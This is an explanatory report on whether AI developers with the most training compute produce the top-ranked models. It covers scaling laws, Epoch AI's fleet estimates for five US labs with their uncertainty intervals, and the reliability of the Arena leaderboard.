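# Training compute rank and frontier model rank among AI developers

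## The expectation that the most compute would produce the best models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Building a leading one takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and since about 2020 many people in the field have expected the developer with the most computing power, or compute, to have the best model. The obvious test is to compare the five developers that had the most compute in 2025 and 2026, according to *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. All five are American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of Grok, in 2026, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI. Comparing these five with Chinese developers, which have less compute, is a further check.

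### Where the compute goes

A model begins as a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Developers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the parameters so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes for one model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One multiplication is one FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, gave a rule of thumb that the field still uses:

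C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Large training runs in 2024 and 2025 used roughly 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

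Converting a number of chips to FLOP also requires the length of the run and the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations. That share, called model FLOP utilization (MFU), is well below 100%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese companies, and less for reinforcement learning. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, run for 100 days at 30% utilization, they perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Halving the utilization or the number of days halves the total, so the number of chips alone gives little information about the size of any one run.

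Developers also mix chips of different makes. To add them up, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by an H100's and reports the total in H100-equivalents (H100e). One of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips counts as about 2.3 H100e.

Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how success is measured using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over a body of text, and lower is better. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3; at one in two, the loss would be 0.69.

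A pretrained model continues text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training includes training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Raschka describes pretraining as giving the model knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge. Since September 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This category is blurry because, as Epoch AI points out, heavier reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

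Inference means running the finished model for users. It takes chips that could otherwise be used for training or research, and reasoning models need more of it because they write many tokens per answer. A developer can therefore improve its models' answers by using more inference compute, which training totals don't count.

### Scaling laws

The best argument for the expectation is an empirical regularity. Kaplan and colleagues trained a large number of models, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured their loss on text held back from training. When neither data nor model size was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in compute:

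L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that depends on details like how the text is split into tokens. The exponent matters more because it determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and each doubling by about 3%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

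Such predictability was valuable to a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single run. It also matched the visible progress of the GPT series. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation before GPT-5. Wei (2024), an OpenAI researcher, wrote in the slides *Intuitions on Language Models*, "You should expect to get a better language model if you scale up compute."

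The scaling law found by Kaplan and colleagues describes what happens when one developer scales up the same approach. They used the same kind of network and the same collection of web text throughout. Rival companies differ in their data, methods and staff, and the law doesn't measure how much those differences affect their models.

DeepMind supplied an early example of how much they can be worth. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed budget between parameters and tokens. They fitted the loss with a formula of three terms:

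L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text itself, and no amount of compute removes it. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any new compute into size, so that ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this against the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their new model, Chinchilla, used the same amount of compute but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. It beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice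 exam.

The resulting rule of about 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes the loss for a given training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. Developers often train a smaller model on far more data than the rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. A company with many users therefore has good reason to use its training compute in a way that does not produce the best possible model.

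The exponent is also small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that large multiples of compute can bring only modest reductions in loss, and treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slope differs between experimental settings. If Kaplan's exponent held, a developer with twice its rival's compute would start with a loss about 3% lower. Better data or a better training recipe could plausibly offset that difference, but a tenfold compute advantage would be much harder to overcome.

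The argument also requires that models with lower loss be more capable, since buyers want capability rather than low loss. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found a correlation of about -0.95 between benchmark scores and a measure closely related to loss, across models with different sizes, tokenizers and training data. This strongly supports the link, but more recent evidence complicates it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed comparing developers by loss and published OpenAI's own figures, measured on a held-out sample of the company's code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. He concluded that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training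 and reasoning.

Pretraining progress then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had been falling by about 0.02 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.16 a year since. It is unclear how much of the faster decline came from extra compute, because OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka said he would still love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Loss is also a poor way to rank companies because, as thezvi points out, it leaves out post-training and varies with the tokenizer and the data set.

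### Who expected it

In August 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, Patel and Nishball (2023) argued in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google's hardware would enable its forthcoming Gemini model to surpass GPT-4. They pointed to earlier models as precedent. Google's Meena, trained with 14 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, had briefly been the best language model in the world. Months later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which used over 4,000 times more compute by their count, and the difference in performance was "massive". They thought Google now had the advantage. Business Insider quoted their forecast that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of 2023, with a clear path to twentyfold a year later.

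Elon Musk made a more specific prediction in July 2024, saying that xAI hoped to release Grok 3 by December and that it "should be the most powerful AI in the world at that point" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, Fortune). He based this on Colossus, a data center in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, compared with about 15,000 used for Grok 2. xAI's page about the site, *Our gigafactory of compute*, says the company doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips and plans to expand it to a million. It also states the premise that "Progress in AI is driven by compute".

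Meta expressed a similar expectation a year later, after its models had fallen behind. Mark Zuckerberg told staff in a memo published by Fortune (2025) that Meta's business could support "significantly more compute than smaller labs". Two weeks later, he promised the new Meta Superintelligence Labs industry-leading levels of compute and, according to investingLive's summary, by far the most compute per researcher.

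The people who made these forecasts had a stake in them. Musk was promoting a product, and Zuckerberg was hiring; he said, in remarks Okemwa reported for Windows Central, that compute per researcher helps attract the best people. Zuckerberg also did not think chips would be enough. SemiAnalysis reported that he saw Meta as short of talent as well as compute. Still, all three companies spent substantial sums on the expectation that the most compute would produce the best models.

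### Three versions of the claim

Patel and Nishball were impressed by how much compute Google owned, Zuckerberg promised chips to one lab, and Musk was talking about a single model. "The most compute" can therefore refer to a company, a lab or a model, and the evidence bears on each differently. Testing any of these versions also requires a ranking of models. The main candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

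The **ownership claim** is that the company that owns the most chips has the best model. It would gain support if Google consistently ranked high and Meta ranked above companies that own few chips. Long periods with OpenAI or Anthropic in the lead would count against it, since both mostly rent their chips. Taken literally, the claim covers more companies than the usual five. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so Amazon, Microsoft and even Oracle should also be contenders.

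If the company with the most compute does not produce the best models, that is only weak evidence about whether compute improves models. The company's AI lab cannot train on chips that the company rents out or uses for other businesses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, and that about half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to Anthropic.

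The **fleet claim** is that the lab that uses the most chips has the best model. A lab's compute fleet is all the compute it can use at a given date, owned or rented, for research, training and inference. If the claim is right, ranking labs by fleet size should give roughly the same order as ranking them by their best models, and a lab that rises in the fleet ranking should later rise in the model ranking. A lab that stayed ahead through several releases with a smaller fleet would be evidence against the claim, provided the difference in fleet size exceeded the margin of error, which is wide for some labs.

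Spearman's rank correlation coefficient measures how closely developers' ranking by training compute matches their ranking by frontier model. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and -1 when one reverses the other. With only five developers, there are 120 possible orders, and a coefficient of 0.9 or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so anything short of near-perfect agreement on a single date is weak evidence that the two are related.

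Even a high coefficient could mislead, because having a good model also helps a lab get more compute. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's chips because their revenue is growing so fast, and part of any lab's fleet serves customers who already came for a good model. The test should therefore use the fleet a lab had while it was developing a model, since its fleet after the model succeeded may be an effect of that success.

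The **training-run claim** is that the model with the largest final training run is the best. The final training run is the one that directly produced the released model, excluding earlier experiments. This version is the closest to the scaling laws and the easiest to refute. If it is correct, each record-breaking run should produce a model that ranks first on release and stays first until a model from a larger run, or a much later model, overtakes it. Release dates matter because methods improve, so a model from 2026 should beat one from 2024 trained with equal compute. The claim would be undermined if a model lost to a contemporary with a much smaller run, especially if both came from the same developer and so had roughly the same data and staff behind them. However, developers seldom publish the compute used to train their models, and Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models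 since early 2025.

The fleet claim could easily be true even if the training-run claim is false. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The final runs probably made up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, since they keep the chips busier. A lab with a huge fleet might use it to find a better training recipe and then need only a medium-sized final run. If the leaders got ahead this way, the training-run claim is wrong but the fleet claim still holds, and compute mattered mostly through experiments that outsiders never see.

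## How much compute each developer had, and how uncertain the estimates are

Testing the fleet claim requires knowing the size of each lab's chip fleet, but no lab publishes a full count. The best public estimates date from September 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the calculation for each lab. The estimates include all of a lab's chips, even idle ones, but exclude chips that a parent company keeps for other purposes.

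Each estimate multiplies several uncertain inputs. Epoch AI gives every input a range, draws random values from those ranges many times, and reports the median result with a 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile). Epoch AI says that setting the ranges involved some guesswork. The reliability of the intervals therefore depends on its judgments, which are much better founded for some labs than for others.

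### How Epoch AI estimates each fleet

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, but it gave the figures as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into H100e, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. An H100 needs about 1,275 watts, counting its share of the server. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 1,833 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e, so it provides much more compute per gigawatt. OpenAI's estimated compute therefore roughly quadrupled each year while its power roughly tripled, reaching a median estimate of 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025.

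The main uncertainty is whether the gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the equipment alone. If they cover the whole facility, the true compute figure is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. OpenAI's reported cloud bills provide a check on the power-based estimates. Dividing the 2025 bill of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices, and adjusting for growth during the year, gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power-based estimate. The same method gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, a third more than the power-based estimate of 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, but the choice of method changes the ranking at the end of 2024, when OpenAI comes second to DeepMind using power and first using cloud bills.

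Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on a competitor's figure for its power capacity. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI, in a memo to investors, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW and its own at 1.9 GW. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic. It assumes that about half of the power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide around 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 980 for Anthropic's Nvidia and Google chips.

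Anthropic probably had more compute than its cloud spending suggests. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's bill, whereas its 1.4 GW of power was about three quarters of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had paid OpenAI's prices and grown at the same pace during the year, that bill would imply around 0.7 million H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and another in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia and Google chips, so a total of only 0.7 million seems unlikely. Cheaper chips and a build-up late in the year could explain the small bill.

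No power figure exists for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimates its compute from spending. It estimates that Anthropic was then spending about $3.6 billion a year on compute. Dividing by $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100e.

DeepMind's estimate begins with its parent's chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks 3.4 million were installed and running. Some of the half that served Google Cloud still counts as DeepMind's, because Google Cloud also runs the Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI credits DeepMind with 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

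3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million

The full model's median is 1.58 million. Google disclosed the even split, but the 35% and the 57% are guesses based on indirect evidence, with ranges of 20 to 60% and 40 to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported almost $17 billion of 2025 expenses in a category that is mostly shared AI research. That is close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development, so DeepMind's research fleet was plausibly about as large as OpenAI's. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. If so, that training and the inference for Google's consumer products would together leave little or nothing for the company's other AI systems. Google did not disclose the cloud split for 2024, and Epoch AI calls its range of 25 to 75% for DeepMind's share that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

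The estimate for Meta is also uncertain, because its recommendation systems used a large part of its compute. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, with perhaps 1.7 million running. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs got between 33 and 80% of Meta's compute, adds a small allowance for rented chips, and estimates a total of just under 1 million H100e. The evidence for that range is thin. It consists of podcast remarks by analysts, SemiAnalysis's models and Meta's statement that most of its 2025 capital spending would go to its core business. That statement is weak evidence because capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI. The estimate for 2024 has a lower bound, because Meta said it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models.

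xAI's estimate needs the least inference of this sort, since it rests mainly on chip counts that the company and SpaceX have stated. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 held 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 held another 110,000 Blackwells. Together they come to 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI is unsure how many chips xAI rented elsewhere, with a range of 30,000 to 120,000 H100e, and whether part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running at the end of December.

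### The estimates and their intervals

The table gives the medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | What the disclosed gigawatts measure |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | DeepMind's share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | A rival's estimate of its power (2025); its spending rate (2024) |
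| Meta | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | The AI lab's share of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.62M (0.55M–0.70M) | Rented chips and start dates |

xAI's figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The documentation gives 0.64 million, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.79 million, and the comparisons below hold with either version.

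At the end of 2024, the compute intervals overlap for every pair of the five labs except OpenAI and xAI, where OpenAI had more. At the end of 2025, xAI's interval is entirely below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but it overlaps with Meta's. The intervals of the four larger labs all overlap with one another.

Requiring separate intervals is a strict test, though, because two labs' intervals can overlap even when their order is fairly clear. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, meaning that an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor, the probability that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 is about 90%. The probability is above 90% for Meta over xAI, roughly 80% for DeepMind over Anthropic, about 70% for Anthropic over Meta, and about 60% for OpenAI over DeepMind, which is not much better than chance.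 DeepMind's lead over OpenAI at the end of 2024 is similarly uncertain, and Anthropic and xAI were practically tied at that time.

Epoch AI is more confident about one of these pairs, and writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI" in 2025. That seems right, because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money that year, and some possible errors, such as in the number of H100e per megawatt, would shift both estimates in the same direction. So it is reasonable to assume that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic and that xAI probably had the least. The order of the labs in between is much less certain.

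Analysts have also disagreed by more than these intervals might suggest. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reported SemiAnalysis's projection that xAI would pass Meta and Anthropic in compute by the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's later median estimates put xAI behind both at the end of that year. SemiAnalysis was forecasting and may have counted different chips, but using its projection would have moved xAI from last place to third or higher.

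Errors like these affect the comparison with model rankings. If two adjacent labs in the five-lab compute ranking swap places, Spearman's coefficient changes by 0.1 times the difference between their model ranks. Putting OpenAI and DeepMind in the wrong order could therefore shift the coefficient by 0.1 to 0.4.

The fleets were also fairly close in size. The largest median estimate was about twice the smallest at the end of 2024 and 2.8 times the smallest at the end of 2025. If both labs devote the same share of their fleet to one training run, a 2.8-fold compute advantage lowers the loss by about 5%, using the exponent found by Kaplan and colleagues. Growth over time was much larger than the gap between labs. OpenAI's fleet grew about 17-fold in two years, so it probably had as many H100e in the spring of 2025 as xAI had that December. At that rate, a lab can make up for a gap of this size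 by releasing its model eight months after a rival.

### Chips owned and chips used

Ranking the same companies by the chips they own gives a very different order. Google comes first and Meta second, followed by xAI's parent, SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, come last. Meta owned more compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, yet its AI lab probably used less than 60% as much as OpenAI did. The ownership claim is therefore doubtful unless OpenAI and Anthropic also have poor models.

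Even "use" is ambiguous when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do it with Anthropic's, all on their own chips. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounting. Anthropic pays for the compute and books the revenue, so these chips count toward its fleet and make up roughly 10% of it. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used, so they don't count toward its fleet, although they could increase its total by up to a quarter. Treating the two companies alike would widen OpenAI's lead. The difference would matter little for model quality, since a lab may be unable to move chips that run another company's service to research.

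### Inference, experiments and final runs

A lab's models depend as much on how it divides its compute as on how much it has. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training, about $2 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference. The research figure depends on how Epoch AI read press reports, which gave $1 billion a year after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years. The reports drew on documents that investors received in September 2024, so the last quarter's figures were projections. Research and training together made up nearly three quarters of the total spending, and the final training runs of released models made up about 7%.

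By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Anthropic devoted about 60% to research and development, based on Epoch AI's estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on that and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Applying these shares to the fleets at the end of 2025 gives OpenAI around 0.9 million H100e for research and development and Anthropic around 0.7 million. OpenAI's lead is about 25% by this measure, compared with nearly 50% in total compute. The calculation is crude because it applies a whole year's spending to a single date, but it is probably a better guide to the labs' ability to improve their models than total compute is.

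On this measure DeepMind may have been ahead of both. From Alphabet's accounts, Epoch AI infers that DeepMind had about 1 million H100e for research and development at the end of 2025. It calls this weak evidence because nobody outside Google knows how much of the spending in those accounts went to compute rather than salaries. DeepMind mostly uses Google's own TPUs and pays no cloud provider's profit margin, and Epoch AI estimates that it pays less than half as much per unit of compute as a company that rents Nvidia chips. Comparing the labs by spending would therefore understate DeepMind's compute.

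Final training runs account for the smaller part of research and development compute, and their share varies by developer. Denain and Wu put it at 9.6% for OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. These differences can reverse a ranking. Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute and MiniMax $141 million, in periods that only partly overlapped, but multiplying by the shares gives about $27 million for Z.ai's final runs and $32 million for MiniMax's. MiniMax's figure includes its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share falls to about 12% and its final runs to around $17 million, which is the relevant figure for comparing language models and puts MiniMax back below Z.ai.

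### Estimating the compute of one run

When a developer publishes a model's parameter and token counts, the 6ND rule gives its pretraining compute directly. The leading closed labs rarely do, and outsiders have to work from the hardware instead:

C = n × p × t × u

Here n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, t is the length of the run in seconds and u is the model FLOP utilization (MFU). An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s therefore perform

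100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

At 20% utilization, the same chips perform half as many operations in 90 days as they would at 40%. At 11%, a figure reported for xAI, they perform fewer than 10^26. An estimate based on the exact chips and dates can therefore still be off by a factor of two or more.

Chips fall short of full speed when they wait for data from memory or from one another, and when a run fails and has to restart. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining on H800 chips. Other developers may do better, since H800s have slower connections than H100s. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Utilization is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time writing out attempts, which is inference. As reinforcement learning takes up more of training,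 a cluster's size becomes a poorer guide to the FLOP that go into a model.

A change of units can also cause a twofold error. The fleet estimates use H100 equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. An H100's 8-bit peak is 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak, so using the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit training run doubles the compute estimate. Developers can train in 8-bit, but they don't always say whether they did.

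The length of a training run matters as much as the number of chips, since 50,000 chips running for 180 days provide the same compute as 100,000 running for 90. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. On the current trend, runs would reach that limit around 2027, and further growth in compute would then have to come from more or faster chips.

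The formula gives wide ranges for real models. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives 3.6 to 16.5 million chip-days, more than a fourfold range even before accounting for uncertainty about utilization. The realistic range is narrower, because both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o spans a factor of five, and its estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, spans a factor of one hundred. If the estimates for two closed models differ by less than a factor of two or three, it is unsafe to say which used more training compute.

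The lab with the fewest chips could have had the largest final training run if it was willing to give up enough of its experiments and inference. At the end of 2024, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have taken up half of xAI's fleet and about a quarter of OpenAI's. A year later, it would have been about 6% of OpenAI's.

### Fleets in late 2026

Nobody has published comparable estimates, with uncertainty intervals, for late 2026. The most recent figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly in dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that its compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in Fortune by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*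 puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. OpenAI's budget averages $12.5 billion a quarter, so by this measure Anthropic's spending rose from two fifths of OpenAI's to about four fifths.

Forecasts differ on whether Anthropic will have caught up with OpenAI in power capacity by the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI, some third parties expect both companies to have 5 to 6 GW by then. taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI's memo put Anthropic at 3 to 4 GW. OpenAI had an interest in a low estimate, and it wrote the memo before Anthropic signed several of its largest contracts. Even OpenAI's estimate would mean Anthropic more than doubled its capacity in a year.

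It has also become harder to estimate how many chips a developer has from what it spends. From October 2026, Google is to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, equivalent to around 280,000 H100s (280,000 H100e). On that basis, the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in August 2025. Anthropic may be paying a similar premium for its SpaceX chips. If so, an estimate based on its spending and 2025 prices would greatly overstate its fleet.

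xAI's fleet was the best known of the five at the end of 2025, and SpaceX's rental business has since made it harder to estimate. Colossus 1 and 2 held about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, which by Epoch AI's reckoning left xAI with around 1.1 million. The terms, which Willison (2026) quoted from SpaceX's own filing, were $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. That comes to roughly $45 billion over three years. By October, Forlini reported, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, so Anthropic has evidently contracted for much more than it did in May. Google's chips come out of the total too. In the other direction, Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. xAI might therefore have more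 or less compute now than it had in the summer, and either it or Anthropic could change the balance at three months' notice.

There is even less evidence about DeepMind's and Meta's compute. Google said that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter. That is more than Epoch's median estimate of DeepMind's total compute nine months earlier, but it is unknown how many of the new chips will go to DeepMind. Meta has been renting capacity from several cloud companies since late 2025 and may start selling some of its own.

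## How leaderboards rank developers, and how far they can be trusted

The two main rankings of models, Arena and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), easily separate a leading model from one that led two years earlier. They are much less reliable for telling which of two leading developers is ahead at a given moment.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

As Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Arena's users send a question to two randomly selected anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer. They can also declare a tie. Each model's share of wins would be a poor score, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every AI model a score, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference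 between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. Two models with equal scores each win half the votes. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%.

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. The formula puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C and should win 76% of the votes between them, even if no user has compared the two. Now suppose users do compare them, and A wins only 70 of 100. No set of scores fits all three results exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make the whole record of votes most probable. These put A 83 points above B, and B 83 points above C. The expected number of wins is then 62 for A over B, 62 for B over C and 72 for A over C, compared with 64, 64 and 70 in the actual votes.

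The scores are estimates, so small leads are unreliable. If a model has 3,000 votes against opponents of about its own strength, the 95% margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. Changing one vote from a loss to a win raises its score by about a quarter of a point, so five changed votes would overturn a one-point lead. If two models really are 10 points apart, the margin of error shrinks to the size of the gap only after about 4,600 head-to-head votes.

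More votes reduce this kind of error, but Arena scores still measure how much people like a model's answers, which is related to capability but not the same thing. Users ask whatever interests them and often can't check whether an answer is correct, so they may reward a pleasant style.

### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that Arena let some developers privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers had submitted models to Arena for the AI company Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer votes than closed models did.

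Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If a developer tested 27 identical copies of a model, some would score above their true score and some below by chance. The highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high, or around 13 points if each copy had 3,000 votes.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, as Arena's operator was then called, similarly estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the gain disappears as new votes come in after release. It also objected that the gain of 100 points or more attributed to *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. LMArena seems to be right about the effect of luck. An error of 11 points changes the expected share of wins by less than two percentage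 points, so it matters only when the leading models are very close.

When the versions really differ, though, the developer learns which one Arena's voters like best. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. That is a reasonable defense of private testing as a service to developers, but private testing also makes the leaderboard less useful for comparing developers, because one that tests 27 versions can tune more closely to voters' preferences than one that tests two. Arena's rules also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use, which caused a controversy over Llama 4.

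Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Developers can train on this data. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model answer the kind of question Arena's users ask, but not that it would double the model's win rate on Arena itself.

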